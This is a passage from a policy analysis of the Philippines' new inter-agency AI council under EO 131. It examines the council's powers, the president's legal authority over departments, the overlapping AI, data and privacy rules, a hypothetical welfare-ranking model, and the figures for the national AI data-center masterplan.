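The council's first chair and vice chair are Ralph Recto and Arsenio Balisacan, if Recto is still Executive Secretary and Balisacan still heads DEPDev after the Cabinet changes of early November. Recto, a former senator, led NEDA, DEPDev's predecessor, in 2008 and 2009 and was later finance secretary. Both men know much more about economic policy than about computing.

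Europa Press describes the council as an inter-institutional body, but neither its report nor Docot's lists the other members. The technology, science and trade secretaries are the most likely, because their departments have been writing the AI policy that the council would coordinate. There would also be good reason to include the labor and education secretaries if the council does much on training. Department heads usually sit on Philippine inter-agency bodies because of the office they hold, and often send an undersecretary in their place.

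Companies and universities may not have seats. The business leaders who proposed an AI task force in August wanted them included, but "inter-agency" normally means that most or all members come from the government. There is good reason to keep companies from voting, since a firm that sells AI to the government has an interest in the standards its products must meet. But companies and universities employ most of the people who know how these systems work, and a council of Cabinet secretaries will need their advice. The council could put these experts in working groups without giving them a vote.

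The choice of secretariat may matter more than the remaining seats. Cabinet secretaries have little time to read technical papers, so the secretariat staff who prepare the agenda will decide much of what the council discusses. They will also have to check whether departments kept their promises. DEPDev is an obvious candidate because it drafted the framework, though it would then be judging the progress of its own plan.

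How often the council meets will also matter. The National Innovation Council, which has the same vice chair, held its eighth meeting on 26 March 2025, according to Daily Guardian's *Philippines Forms AI Think Tank for Policy*. Congress created that body in April 2019, so it had met about once every nine months. That may be enough to approve a long-term strategy, but a department about to sign a contract for an AI system cannot wait nine months for an answer. The new council would need a smaller group of undersecretaries who meet often and can settle routine matters.

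It is unclear whether the council has its own budget. Only Congress can appropriate new money for it, but Marcos can lend the council staff from existing departments and pay its costs from money Congress has already given his office. The Supreme Court accepted that arrangement for a presidential commission in *Biraogo v. Philippine Truth Commission* (2010), though it struck down the commission on other grounds. New money will be hard to get quickly because Marcos signed EO 131 in November, after the late-August deadline for sending Congress the 2027 budget. Any funds for 2027 would have to come from amendments in Congress or from existing budgets.

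Funding affects how well the council can check departments' work. Tupaz and colleagues found that AI governance in ASEAN was better at defining guardrails than at building the staff and systems to enforce them. A council without its own technical staff would have the same weakness, because it would have to rely on each department's account of its own work.

Marcos's orders can take effect quickly. He issued EO 119, on government data, on 13 July 2026, and it took effect two days later, when a newspaper published it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Philippines new data classification and residency framework* (2026). The president can also move the deadlines in an executive order. Marcos did so in Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 103* (2025), which gave the national government more time to hand certain functions over to local governments, a transition begun under a 2021 order. If EO 131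 sets dates for the council's first plan or report, he can postpone them in the same way.

### What the council can do

The council will oversee policy, infrastructure and workforce, according to a Newsbytes.PH headline. Each area involves several departments. In infrastructure, for example, the science department runs computing facilities for research, while DICT is responsible for government systems. Workforce training involves the education and labor departments as well as the agencies that hire the trainees.

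The council is also suited to investment matters because its chair, the Executive Secretary, already handles them. When Marcos moved the investment adviser's functions to the Executive Secretary in January, he wrote that the president's office needed "a robust monitoring system" for its economic initiatives, Gita-Carlos reported. A company that wants to build a data center might need permits, power and land from different agencies, and the Executive Secretary could take up all three requests at once.

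The council's powers in these areas depend heavily on the verbs in the order. Europa Press reports that the council will coordinate, facilitate and supervise both the framework and the government's other AI initiatives. Daguno-Bersamina wrote that it would "oversee" the framework's implementation. Europa Press's account does not include the stronger or more specific verbs "recommend", "approve" and "issue". The difference would matter if, for example, DICT and the health department were each preparing rules on chatbots in public hospitals and their drafts conflicted.

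| Verb | What the council could do about the two drafts | In Europa Press's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Bring the departments together and press them to agree on one text | Yes |
| Facilitate | Find them lawyers, test data or technical help | Yes |
| Supervise | Check whether both departments follow the agreed text, and report delays to the president | Yes |
| Recommend | Advise the president to choose one draft | No, but a body that reports to the president can normally do this |
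| Approve | Stop either department from issuing its rules without the council's consent | No |
| Issue | Write the hospital rules itself | No |

"Supervise" is the strongest of the three reported verbs, but it has a narrow meaning in Philippine law. In *Mondano v. Silvosa* (1955), the Supreme Court defined supervision as making sure that subordinate officers perform their duties. That falls short of control, which would let the council reverse a department's decisions. The distinction may not help much here because Europa Press wrote in Spanish, and *supervisar* could be a translation of "monitor" or "oversee" in the signed English text.

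The House of Representatives' think tank, the Congressional Policy and Budget Research Department, had wanted a similar coordinating council. The department urged Marcos to issue an executive order on AI that included a government-wide AI council, as a temporary measure until Congress passed a law, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation*. The proposal's author, Ephraim Valenzuela, described the council as a "coordinating mechanism".

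### The president's power behind the council

Even if the council can only coordinate, the president can order departments to follow its advice. Article VII, Section 17 of the Constitution gives the president control of the departments and a duty to ensure that officials faithfully execute the laws. The Supreme Court relied on that duty in *Biraogo* when it accepted that a president could create a fact-finding commission without a statute. A council of officials who already work for the president probably has an even stronger legal basis.

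In the hospital example, the secretariat would compare the two drafts and ask the departments to agree. If they refused, the council could recommend a solution to Marcos. He could then sign a memorandum order, the form the Administrative Code sets for instructions to a particular officer or office, and both secretaries would have to follow it. Cabinet secretaries serve at the president's pleasure, so he could dismiss one who kept refusing.

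Marcos might not need to sign anything himself. In *Lacson-Magallanes v. Paño* (1967), a land dispute, the Executive Secretary had reversed a decision that the agriculture secretary had upheld. The losing company argued that one Cabinet member could not overrule another. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Executive Secretary had acted by authority of the president, and the decision stood unless the president disapproved it. The council's chair can therefore overrule a department, which the council itself may not be able to do.

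The chair also gained influence from Republic Act 12231, the Government Optimization Act of 2025. The act set up a Committee on Optimizing the Executive Branch, which the Executive Secretary also chairs. The committee studies what agencies do, and on its recommendation the president can create or deactivate them, Esguerra reported. The president can also transfer functions between agencies. If the AI council found that the trade and science departments' AI research centers were doing the same work, its chair could take the matter to the optimization committee and the president could merge the centers, which gives the departments a reason to cooperate beforehand.

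This power is limited where a statute has given a job to a particular department. For example, the law that created DICT, which Malacañan Palace cited in a 2026 order, makes it the executive branch's "primary policy, planning, coordinating, implementing, and administrative entity" for information and communications technology. Marcos can tell the DICT secretary how to do that work, but he cannot use EO 131 to repeal the law or permanently give the work to the council. The optimization act may let him move functions more freely if he follows its procedure.

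### Who has to comply

Two Supreme Court cases about identity cards show the legal limits on executive orders about technology. In 1996 President Fidel Ramos ordered a national computerized identification system by administrative order. An inter-agency committee ran it, with the Executive Secretary as chair and the head of NEDA among the members, much like the leadership of the AI council. Senator Blas Ople sued, and in *Ople v. Torres* (1998) the court struck the order down. It held that such a system needed a law, because people without the card would have trouble dealing with the government. It also found that the order did too little to protect people's privacy.

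In 2005, President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo issued a more modest order. It told government agencies that already issued identity cards to use a common format and collect the same limited data, and it put NEDA in charge. The court upheld the order in *Kilusang Mayo Uno v. Director-General* (2006) because it concerned agencies under the president's control and work they were already doing. The justices also noted that the order did not cover the courts or the Commission on Elections, and that a compulsory system for every branch of government would need legislation. Congress passed a national identification law in 2018.

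By the same reasoning, Marcos can probably require all departments to test their chatbots the same way. His legal authority would be much weaker if he required citizens to go through a new AI system to receive benefits, particularly if the system gathered new personal data. The council will have to watch for this limit when it moves from internal standards to services that people cannot avoid.

| Body | The president's authority over it | What the council can expect |
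|---|---|---|
| Executive departments and bureaus | Control | Compliance, once the president or Executive Secretary gives an instruction |
| Provinces, cities and towns | General supervision | Compliance with existing law, and persuasion for anything more |
| National Privacy Commission | Limited, since Congress made it an independent body | Help with policy, but no say in how it decides a complaint |
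| Courts and Congress | None | Voluntary cooperation |
| Civil Service Commission, Commission on Elections and Commission on Audit | None over their decisions, since the Constitution makes them independent | Voluntary cooperation |
| Central bank | Very limited, for the same reason | Voluntary cooperation |
| Private companies | Only what statutes and contracts provide | Indirect influence |

Some bodies outside the council's authority matter to AI policy. The council could have the president direct DICT to revise Joint Circular 003, for example, but it would have to persuade the Civil Service Commission, which issued the circular with DICT. The central bank supervises banks, which are likely to use AI for credit scoring and fraud detection. If the central bank and the National Privacy Commission disagreed about a credit-scoring model, neither the council nor its chair could simply impose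 an answer.

Creating offences is also a matter for Congress, and House Bill 13 would do so for certain uses of AI, according to Policy Observatory's *HB 00013* (2025). The president also needs a statute to require licenses, because a rule that no company may offer an AI system without the council's permission would prohibit something that is now lawful.

The council still has two ways to influence private companies. One is through government contracts, because agencies could write the council's standards into them. EO 119 already covers private firms that handle government data on an agency's behalf, as Baker McKenzie points out, so a cloud provider that wants this work has to follow the order's rules. A company with no government customers could ignore such contract terms.

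The other way to impose requirements is through regulators that already have legal powers. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, is part of the health department and regulates medical devices. The president could tell it to examine AI diagnostic tools first and to use tests the council prefers. The binding duty would come from the law on medical devices rather than from EO 131, and a company could challenge any requirement that went beyond that law. This approach works only where a suitable law exists. A company that sells AI tutors to parents may have to follow general rules on privacy and consumer protection, but no regulator has an obvious power to test how well the tutor teaches.

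### Who should chair the council

Marcos could have let a technical department lead, as he had four months earlier in EO 119. That order made DICT a co-chair of the committee on data classification, PTV News reported. DICT has engineers, experience with government systems and a legal mandate for technology policy. It would need less help than the Executive Secretary to judge whether a proposed standard was realistic.

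But DICT was one of the departments competing to write AI policy, and the science and trade secretaries might have treated its rulings as mere opinions. DICT also runs many of the systems a council ought to check. The science department would have had similar problems, since it leads the national AI strategy and would have been judging its own programs against those of its rivals.

As chair, the Executive Secretary has no AI program to defend and can settle disputes in the president's name, but has limited time for the council. The same official also handles investment policy, chairs the optimization committee and deals with the daily business of the president's office. A typhoon or a political crisis will usually take priority over a meeting on AI standards. The post can also change hands quickly. Marcos had appointed three Executive Secretaries by the end of 2025, less than four years into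 his term, and each new chair will have to learn the subject or leave it to the staff.

An independent regulator would be better than the council at judging the government. Suppose the welfare department used software that wrongly cut off aid to thousands of families. The council would report the failure to the president, whose department had caused it, and neither the council nor the president would have much reason to publish the details. Commissioners with fixed terms could investigate without risking their jobs. They could also act against private companies if Congress gave them the power.

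But Marcos could not have created such a regulator by executive order, and a law might have taken years to have any effect. Congress passed the Data Privacy Act in 2012, but the National Privacy Commission did not have its first commissioners until 2016. A new regulator would also compete with DICT and the science department for a small number of AI specialists.

The Executive Secretary was the best choice of chair for the immediate problem of equal departments with overlapping plans, but is a much weaker choice for deciding whether a system is safe. The council could partly make up for this by giving the technical work to a standing group from DICT, the science department and universities, and by publishing its findings. The Commission on Audit, which does not answer to the president, could also examine what agencies spend on AI and what they get for the money.

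### The record of the mining council

The Philippines has had a similar council since 2012, when President Benigno Aquino III created the Mining Industry Coordinating Council by executive order. Most of its members were Cabinet secretaries, but it also included the head of the commission on indigenous peoples and the president of a union of local authorities. The council outlasted the presidencies of Aquino and his successor, Rodrigo Duterte. In August 2026, Marcos reorganized it through EO 122, which also set a national policy for critical minerals, according to Geducos (2026), in *Marcos sets framework for critical minerals industry, reorganizes mining council*. Like EO 131, that order combines a policy framework with a council.

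A council can last without a statute, but the mining council's record in a serious dispute is less encouraging. In February 2017 Environment Secretary Gina Lopez ordered 23 mines closed and five others suspended. She chaired the council jointly with Finance Secretary Carlos Dominguez, whose department had to worry about lost revenue and jobs. The council met a week later and agreed to review the mines and advise the environment department.

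The review did not cancel the closure orders, because mining law gives the environment department, not the council, authority over the mines. The companies appealed to Duterte's office, and most kept operating while they waited. The council's reviewers were still working in 2018. By then Lopez had lost her post, because a commission of legislators had refused to confirm her.

The mining companies had to bypass the mining council and go to the president's office. The AI council's chair already works there and can act for the president, so a similar quarrel between the technology and science secretaries should end sooner. However, the environment department could cancel mining contracts and close mines. Most AI companies need no comparable permission from the government, so even a prompt decision by the AI council might have little effect on them.

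The mining council also had to wait for Congress. Aquino's order barred new mining agreements until it passed a law on how the government and the companies would share revenue. The council worked on a proposal, but Congress did not enact it while Aquino was in office. Duterte lifted the ban in 2021, and Congress did not complete a new tax system for large metal mines until 2025, thirteen years after the order.

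## The existing rules the council has to coordinate

Philippine government agencies already had to follow several sets of rules on AI when Marcos signed EO 131. Joint Circular 003 covers their use of AI, EO 119 covers the data they hold, and the Data Privacy Act covers personal data. The Supreme Court has separate rules for the courts. All but the Data Privacy Act date from 2026, so agencies had less than a year's experience with most of them.

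| Rule | Issuer and date | Who has to follow it | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Circular 003 | DICT and the Civil Service Commission, 9 June 2026 | Government agencies, and their suppliers indirectly | Unclear, though general civil service discipline probably applies |
| EO 119 | President Marcos, 13 July 2026 | National agencies, state corporations and state universities, and companies that handle data for them | Administrative sanctions for officials, plus any liability under other laws |
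| Data Privacy Act | Congress, 2012 | Government bodies and companies that process personal data | Prison, fines and orders to stop processing |
| Supreme Court's framework for the judiciary | Supreme Court, 18 February 2026 | Judges, court staff, lawyers, other court users and suppliers | The Court's existing powers of discipline |

If an official cannot obey two of these rules at once, the one with the higher legal rank usually applies. A Republic Act prevails over an executive order, which prevails over a department's circular. Legal rank does not help in the more common case, where an official can obey both rules but has to do much the same work twice.

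### Joint Circular 003

DICT published a draft of these rules on 18 April 2024. The draft covered the executive branch, state corporations and local governments, and encouraged the other branches to adopt its principles, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published DICT draft memorandum on the principles and guidelines* (2024). The Civil Service Commission joined the work because AI changes what government employees do. In its *Public Consultation on the Proposed Principles and Guidelines*, the commission promised to retrain staff and add suitable courses to its online learning system. The two offices issued the final circular almost 26 months after the draft.

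Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the circular as principles-based, with requirements on governance, accountability and data protection. Rules of this kind usually set an aim and let each agency decide how to meet it. The same rules can then apply to both a translation tool and fraud-detection software, but a cautious agency may not know when it has done enough to comply. The draft covered local governments, but it is unclear whether the final version still does.

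Baker McKenzie's summary of the circular does not mention a penalty. The general civil service rules probably cover some violations, since they already treat a breach of reasonable office rules as an offence. An employee who pasted people's medical records into a public chatbot could face a disciplinary case even if the circular had no penalties of its own.

Agencies have to hold outside developers to the same standards, so a private supplier's binding duties will mostly come from its contract. A supplier that breaks them could lose the contract or owe damages.

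On 22 June 2026, 13 days after the circular came out, DICT announced a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud, a large supplier that it now has to check. The "AI Agents for Public Sector" program will give government employees access to Google's Gemini Enterprise and Workspace tools, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Google Cloud ink pact for AI, cybersecurity for gov't services* (2026). Because DICT helps write the rules for government AI and also arranges for other agencies to get it, an outside check on the Google tools would be more convincing than DICT's own.

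### Executive Order 119

The 1964 policy that EO 119 replaced generally required agencies to keep all government data, even routine data, inside the country, according to Castillo (2026) in *Government updates 60-year-old data policy for the cloud and AI era*. DICT nevertheless adopted a "Cloud First" policy in 2017. Galla (2026) argues in *Governance Meets Reality* that the department should review that policy now that some data must stay in the country.

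Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 119* (2026) sorts government data by the harm that disclosure could cause:

| Class | Likely harm from disclosure | Where agencies may keep the data |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to the nation | Philippine territory, including embassies |
| Secret | Danger to national security or serious injury to the nation's interests | Philippine territory, including embassies |
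| Confidential | Less serious harm to the nation or government, or "unwarranted injury to an individual" | Philippine territory, unless an oversight committee approves another location beforehand |
| Restricted | Harm that calls for some protection but not a higher class | A secure cloud platform, with encryption |
| Open access | None to national security | A secure cloud platform in any country, with encryption |

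The rule for Secret data comes from PTV News and Castillo. The copy of the order on The Lawphil Project's website has no storage rule for that class and, read literally, would let agencies keep secret documents on a foreign cloud alongside open data. The omission is probably a copying error, as the same copy is also dated July at the top and May at the bottom.

EO 119 strongly affects how agencies can use AI, even though it does not mention AI. Many leading models run on foreign companies' servers, so an employee who gives one a file may be sending government data abroad.

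The agency that creates the data chooses its class after assessing the risks, and records the choice in a registry that DICT maintains. Marcos prohibited overclassification, so agencies cannot mark everything Confidential to be safe. Two agencies with similar records could still choose different classes.

The order does not apply to a company's own commercial data. When a company handles government data, the agency remains responsible for security and has to put suitable safeguards in the contract. An official who fails to comply can face administrative or disciplinary sanctions. The order sets no separate fine for companies.

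Marcos assigned implementation to a Joint Oversight Committee for Data Classification. Its members include the heads of the foreign affairs department, the privacy commission and the statistics authority, but not those of DEPDev or DOST. The committee had 120 days from 15 July to issue detailed guidelines. The deadline was 12 November, the day Marcos signed EO 131, and it is unclear whether the committee met it.

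Agencies have until July 2027 to inventory their data and begin classifying it. They have until July 2028 to comply fully for Top Secret and Secret data, and until July 2029 for everything else. In the meantime, they may keep using their existing services if they take reasonable steps to manage the risks. The Data Privacy Act applies in full throughout.

### The Data Privacy Act

Most of the duties under the Data Privacy Act fall on the "personal information controller", the organization that decides how to use people's data. The controller stays accountable when it hires another company to process the data. The National Privacy Commission's *NPC Advisory No. 2024* (December 2024) explains how the act applies to training, testing and using AI systems.

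A controller has to tell people how it uses their data. It also has to be able to explain which factors the AI system considers, what output the system should produce and how that output could affect them. It has to look for bias and leave out personal data that is unlikely to improve the system. Personal data that anyone can find online is still protected, so a developer needs a lawful basis to collect it.

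People can object to the use of their data, correct it or have it erased, even after a developer has trained a model on it. Removing one person's records from a trained model can be very difficult. If a controller cannot do this, it has to explain why and achieve much the same result another way, such as with a filter that stops the model from revealing the person's details.

The strongest protections apply to automated decisions that pose a significant risk to people's rights. A person with the competence and authority to change the decision must be able to intervene, and the people affected must have a way to contest it.

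The advisory is the privacy commission's reading of the act, and a court could disagree with parts of it. The advisory adds no penalties to those in the act. Under the act, for example, processing sensitive personal information without authority can lead to three to six years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 4 million pesos. The commission can also order an organization to stop processing data, which is probably more useful against a faulty AI system because it can prevent further harm.

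### The Supreme Court's framework for the judiciary

Philippine courts began testing AI for tasks such as transcription and research as early as three years before the Supreme Court adopted rules for it, the Inquirer reports. The Court's framework uses the term "human-centered augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should support human judgment. The rules are mandatory, according to a database entry from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, *Governance Framework on the Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

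A judge may not use AI as the sole, primary or determinative basis for a ruling, and must form the legal reasoning independently. According to *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence* (Olegario, 2026), people who are required to report their use of AI must name the tool and its version, explain its purpose and how far they used it, and describe the human oversight. They must also confirm that they kept the output for possible review and accept responsibility for it.

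Batapa-Sigue (2026) notes that these disclosures extend to fairly ordinary work on court documents, including translation, summaries and proofreading. Courts will therefore have to keep many more records, but a losing party can find out whether software summarized the evidence.

The full Supreme Court must authorize every AI tool the courts use. Its rules ban some systems, including those that track people with biometrics in real time, and treat predictive AI as high-risk. Suppliers must disclose a tool's logic, limitations, safeguards and data models, and must justify withholding anything as a trade secret.

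The Court can already discipline judges, court staff and lawyers, and Batapa-Sigue reports that they cannot escape responsibility by blaming an AI tool. A supplier could lose the Court's permission for its product. Neither Batapa-Sigue nor Olegario mentions a special penalty.

The judiciary's rules are in some ways clearer than those for the executive branch, because one court writes them, approves the tools and disciplines most of the people who use them. But requiring the full court's approval for each tool would be far too slow for the executive branch's thousands of offices. The council would do better to borrow the rule that suppliers must explain their products.

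### An illustration: software that ranks applicants for cash aid

Suppose a national welfare agency has money for 40,000 families and receives 100,000 applications. It buys a model that runs on servers abroad and ranks the applicants by need. This case is hypothetical, but the agreement with Google shows that government offices already plan to use foreign companies' AI.

#### Purchase

Joint Circular 003 requires the agency to make sure that the supplier meets the circular's standards before signing the contract. EO 119 requires contract terms that protect government data. Under the Data Privacy Act, the contractor must register its data processing system with the privacy commission if the contract involves sensitive information about 1,000 or more people. The act counts age, marital status, health and education as sensitive, so almost every application for aid would contain sensitive information.

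The agency also has to assess the system's risks more than once. The privacy commission expects a privacy impact assessment, which examines how a project could harm people through their data. EO 119 calls for a risk assessment to classify the data, with a privacy assessment where the law requires one. If the project is part of the government's e-governance master plan, DICT also has to do its own privacy assessment before publishing the plan, according to PTV News' *PBBM institutionalizes shift to e-governance*. These assessments have different purposes, but staff would answer many of the same questions about what data the system uses, who can see it and what could go wrong.

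Despite all this work, nobody may have tested whether the model ranks poor families correctly. Galla reports that DICT introduced an accreditation scheme in 2026 for companies that test government systems for security weaknesses, but the article mentions no equivalent for accuracy or bias. A secure model could still rank a fishing family too low because the developer trained it mostly on city households. The general principles in Joint Circular 003 and the Data Privacy Act's duty to look for bias are relevant, but the agency would have to design the test itself or pay someone to do it.

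#### Data transfer

The agency next has to decide how to classify the applications under EO 119. Disclosing a family's debts or illnesses could cause "unwarranted injury to an individual", which is part of the definition of Confidential data. If the applications are Confidential, the agency would need the oversight committee's approval before sending the files abroad, and the committee is only required to meet once a quarter.

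But Confidential is a class of Restricted Access Data, which the order limits to matters that need protection for national security. A family's application for aid has nothing to do with national security. On that reading, the files are open access data, and a foreign cloud is acceptable with encryption and other safeguards. The name is misleading, because the Data Privacy Act would still protect the files from publication. A third official might choose Restricted as a compromise. The rule for that class allows secure cloud storage but, unlike the rule for open access data, does not explicitly allow the servers to be anywhere.

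The committee's guidelines should settle this point, because many government records are personal but irrelevant to national security. I would be surprised if Marcos meant to treat them all as either state secrets or open data.

 

The Data Privacy Act also applies to the same transfer, and requires the agency to guarantee protection abroad comparable to that at home. Unless the privacy commission's guidelines provide otherwise, the agency's head must approve access to sensitive information from outside government property, for no more than 1,000 records at a time. Congress wrote that limit in 2012, and it suits an employee with a laptop better than a model that has to compare 100,000 families. The agency could reduce the privacy risk by removing names and identity numbers, but a few details may still identify a family in a small village.

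#### Decision

At a September 2026 forum for officials who monitor and evaluate public programs, Arsenio Balisacan called for human oversight of AI. He said AI could help agencies process information and find problems sooner, but warned that it could repeat or amplify errors in its training data. "Our task, therefore, is not to surrender judgment to automation," he said, as Lopez reported. He wanted officials to understand how the systems work and examine the basis for their outputs.

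His speech did not create a legal duty, but the Data Privacy Act largely supports him. Losing cash aid could seriously affect a poor family, so the agency would need a competent official who can change the result.

The ranking makes this harder. Suppose officials carefully check the 40,000 families at the top of the list and remove those who do not qualify. They have reviewed every grant, but nobody has looked at the other 60,000 applications, so a family that the model wrongly ranked 70,000th has in effect received an automated refusal. The agency might argue that the model only made recommendations and that a person approved the final list. The privacy commission's advisory does not settle whether such a ranking counts as an automated decision. The safest approach would be to treat it as one and have staff check a random sample of the families below the cut-off.

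#### Appeal

A rejected family can use the privacy commission's guidance to ask for an explanation and contest the result. The agency must be able to explain the factors the model considered, and it can do so only if the supplier has disclosed them. The agency should therefore ask for that information in the contract, before paying for the system.

The family could also complain to the privacy commission, which can deal with misuse of the family's data, such as the agency's use of an old address. But the commission does not run the aid program, so a complaint that the program gives too little weight to disability belongs with the welfare agency. Many people will not know which office handles which complaint. EO 119 offers the family little help, since its sanctions are for officials who mishandle government data.

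If the dispute reaches a court, the Supreme Court's framework governs the AI that the judge, court staff and lawyers use, but not the welfare agency's ranking model. The judge could not let an AI tool decide whether the refusal was lawful. The company that supplied the court's transcription software would have had to disclose how the software works, but the Court's rules would not require the same of the company behind the ranking model. The judge could still order the agency to produce evidence about that model.

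If a city hall ran the program, fewer rules would clearly apply. EO 119 only encourages local governments to adopt its provisions, and Joint Circular 003 may not cover them. The family would depend mainly on the Data Privacy Act, even though the software could harm them in the same way.

### Overlapping mandates

Enriquez warned in Fulcrum that separate rules from each agency could produce overlapping mandates. Marcos has since issued EO 119 and EO 131, but agencies have continued to issue rules for their own fields.

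The education department, for example, issued its first comprehensive AI policy for basic education in 2026. The policy allows AI to support teaching and school operations but bans facial recognition tools, according to GMA News' *DepEd issues AI guidelines for basic education, bans facial recognition tools* (2026). It is unclear whether a welfare office could scan a student's face when the student's family applies for aid.

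The central bank took a lighter approach. Its memorandum sets out voluntary principles on bias, privacy and misuse for banks and other financial institutions (Baker McKenzie, 2026). If the welfare agency paid its grants through a bank and the bank's fraud software froze a family's account, the family would have to deal with another institution and its separate set of rules.

Some of this variety is useful. The education department knows more about classrooms than a national council does, and a bank's fraud software needs different tests from a homework assistant. Separate checks can also catch different mistakes. The privacy commission might object to the data a welfare agency wants to collect, even if DICT is satisfied that the servers are secure. The council would do more harm than good if it replaced all these rules with a single text vague enough to fit every case.

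The council could do much more about repeated paperwork and unclear terms. One assessment form could cover Joint Circular 003, EO 119 and the privacy commission's guidance, with extra questions for health or education. The council could also publish standard contract terms, so that a welfare agency would not have to work out what to ask a foreign supplier. These changes would not need a new law, though the Civil Service Commission and the privacy commission would have to agree.

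The classification of aid applications would be a good early test. The oversight committee under EO 119 is responsible for deciding how to classify them, and it reports annually to the president through the Executive Secretary. The Executive Secretary also chairs the AI council and could ask the committee for an answer before the annual report. If the committee and the council each issued their own guidance on personal data in foreign models, Marcos would have added to the overlap that Enriquez described.

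Coordination is much less useful where a rule is missing. The council can ask national agencies to check a sample of rejected applicants, but it cannot give every Filipino an enforceable right to human review, extend the Supreme Court's disclosure rules to private companies, or make the central bank's principles compulsory. It could still find these gaps by following a few real applications from purchase to appeal, and publish where nobody was clearly responsible.

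## Computing capacity, investment and jobs

The council's remit over the government's other AI initiatives probably includes the Philippines AI+ Infrastructure Masterplan, which DICT prepared with the Asian Development Bank. DICT wants the country to have 1.5 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2033, thirty times as much as it has now. A data center is a building full of computers, and developers measure its size by the electricity it can use.

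In June 2026, the masterplan was expected to bring in up to $12 billion, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH masterplan for AI targets up to $12B in investments, 500K jobs* (2026). A Cabinet-level committee had just approved it and sent it to the Economy and Development Council, which Marcos chairs. DICT launched the final version on 8 September, after Marcos had approved it. By then the expected investment was $34.4 billion over eight years, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026).

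### What the money covers

According to MLex's *Philippines unveils $34.4bn AI infrastructure plan* (2026), the September plan contains both the $12 billion figure, which covers only private investment, and the $34.4 billion total, which includes public money. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that the cost rose over the summer. The September total is better compared with the $30 billion that DICT Secretary Henry Aguda mentioned to reporters in June, as reported in GMA News' *DICT sees $30-B investments under 7-year AI infra masterplan*.

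Most of the September breakdown comes from an Inquirer report, *PH sets $34-B plan to catch up in AI race*. The amounts overlap, and rounding means they do not add up exactly.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $34.4 billion | All investment through 2033, about $21 billion of it private and $13.5 billion public |
| $18.2 billion | The part of the total that existing connectivity and energy initiatives already cover |
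| $16.3 billion | The additional money the plan needs, about $10 billion private and $6.3 billion public |
| $14.6 billion | AI computing and data centers, the largest single item |
| $12 billion | Private investment in hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies use |

More than half of the headline $34.4 billion is therefore for projects that companies and agencies were already pursuing. It is unclear how the $12 billion for hyperscale sites fits with the $10 billion of additional private money. DICT may be counting some existing projects, or hoping for more investment than the plan needs.

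The $14.6 billion for computing looks low. Spread over the 1,450 megawatts the country would have to add, it comes to about $10 million per megawatt, roughly what developers pay for the building, power equipment and cooling. An AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws perhaps 2 to 3 kilowatts, so the full capacity could power about 500,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $15 billion. The estimate probably excludes most of them, on the assumption that the companies renting the space would buy their own.

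### How much investors have committed

Aguda said in September that two American hyperscalers, as companies that run the largest cloud services are known, were studying sites and each considering about 200 megawatts over five years. Their combined total of about 400 megawatts would equal the target for the plan's first phase, which runs to 2030. That phase could therefore depend heavily on two companies that were still choosing a location. DICT hoped that serious investors would come forward by the end of 2026 and that projects could proceed as early as 2027.

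A smaller project has a target date of early 2027 for launching its first part, according to Lopez (2026) in *YCO Cloud, SG firm plan 10,000-GPU AI deployment in PH by 2027*. YCO Cloud, a local firm, and Aolani, from Singapore, plan a cluster of 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The energy department expects the country's AI industry to need about 152,000 GPUs, so this project would supply around 7 percent of them.

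The energy department bases its estimate of power demand on 152,000 chips, a figure that does not fit the 2033 target of 1.5 gigawatts well. That target would allow almost 10 kilowatts per chip, several times what one needs. Dividing 400 megawatts by the same number gives a realistic 2.6 kilowatts, so the department may have planned only for the first phase.

DICT's targets have also changed. In February, Aguda wanted 18 gigawatts within a decade, with the first 1.5 gigawatts running by the end of 2027, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT outlines massive 18GW data center expansion to lead ASEAN* (2026). The September plan allows six more years to reach 1.5 gigawatts, which is much more believable given the starting point of 50 megawatts. PLDT's Vitro center in Santa Rosa, which Marcos opened in 2025 as the country's first AI-ready hyperscale site, has a capacity of 50 megawatts, according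 to ABS-CBN News' *Marcos leads launch of country’s first AI-ready, hyperscale data center*.

The bank Citi thinks the Philippines could attract technology projects. But expensive borrowing, uncertain project schedules and competition from other places for the same investment may limit the country's gains, according to *PH must address infrastructure gaps to tap AI boom, says Citi* (Quiambao, 2026). The council can do little about interest rates, but it could shorten schedules by speeding up permits.

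The $6.3 billion of new public money averages almost $800 million a year over eight years. Marcos's approval of the masterplan did not appropriate any of it. In June, Aguda expected an executive order to give the masterplan its final legal form, according to Context.ph's *DICT eyes $30B AI investments under 7-year masterplan*. It is unclear whether EO 131 was meant to do this.

### How much electricity 1.5 gigawatts would take

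Power plants in the Philippines generated about 118 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. A data center runs day and night, so the calculation for a full year at full load is simple:

- 1.5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = about 13.1 terawatt-hours
- 13.1 ÷ 118 = about 11 percent of the 2023 supply

The centers would not always run at full load. At 80 percent load, they would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year, or 9 percent of the country's 2023 generation. The country will also generate more power by 2033. If generation grows by 5 percent a year from 2023, it will reach about 192 terawatt-hours, and the centers at full load would use about 7 percent of it. Both shares would be higher if DICT's 1.5 gigawatts covers only the computers, because cooling them in a tropical climate takes a lot of extra power.

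Afternoon and evening peaks strain a power grid more than total yearly demand does. Demand on Luzon, the main island, reached a record of about 14 gigawatts in April 2024, during a heat wave that led to repeated warnings of low reserves. Another 1.5 gigawatts would have raised that peak by almost 11 percent. Most of the planned sites are on Luzon. The main location in the masterplan is the corridor from Clark to Bataan, northwest of Manila, and Cebu, Iloilo and Davao are possible later locations.

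Energy Undersecretary Maria Francesca Del Rosario said the department would provide the additional power without taking it from Filipino households, according to The Star's *AI masterplan unveiled* (2026). Natural gas plants would meet the immediate need. Renewable sources such as solar and geothermal should supply 40 percent of the power for AI by 2033, and the department will look at nuclear energy for the longer term.

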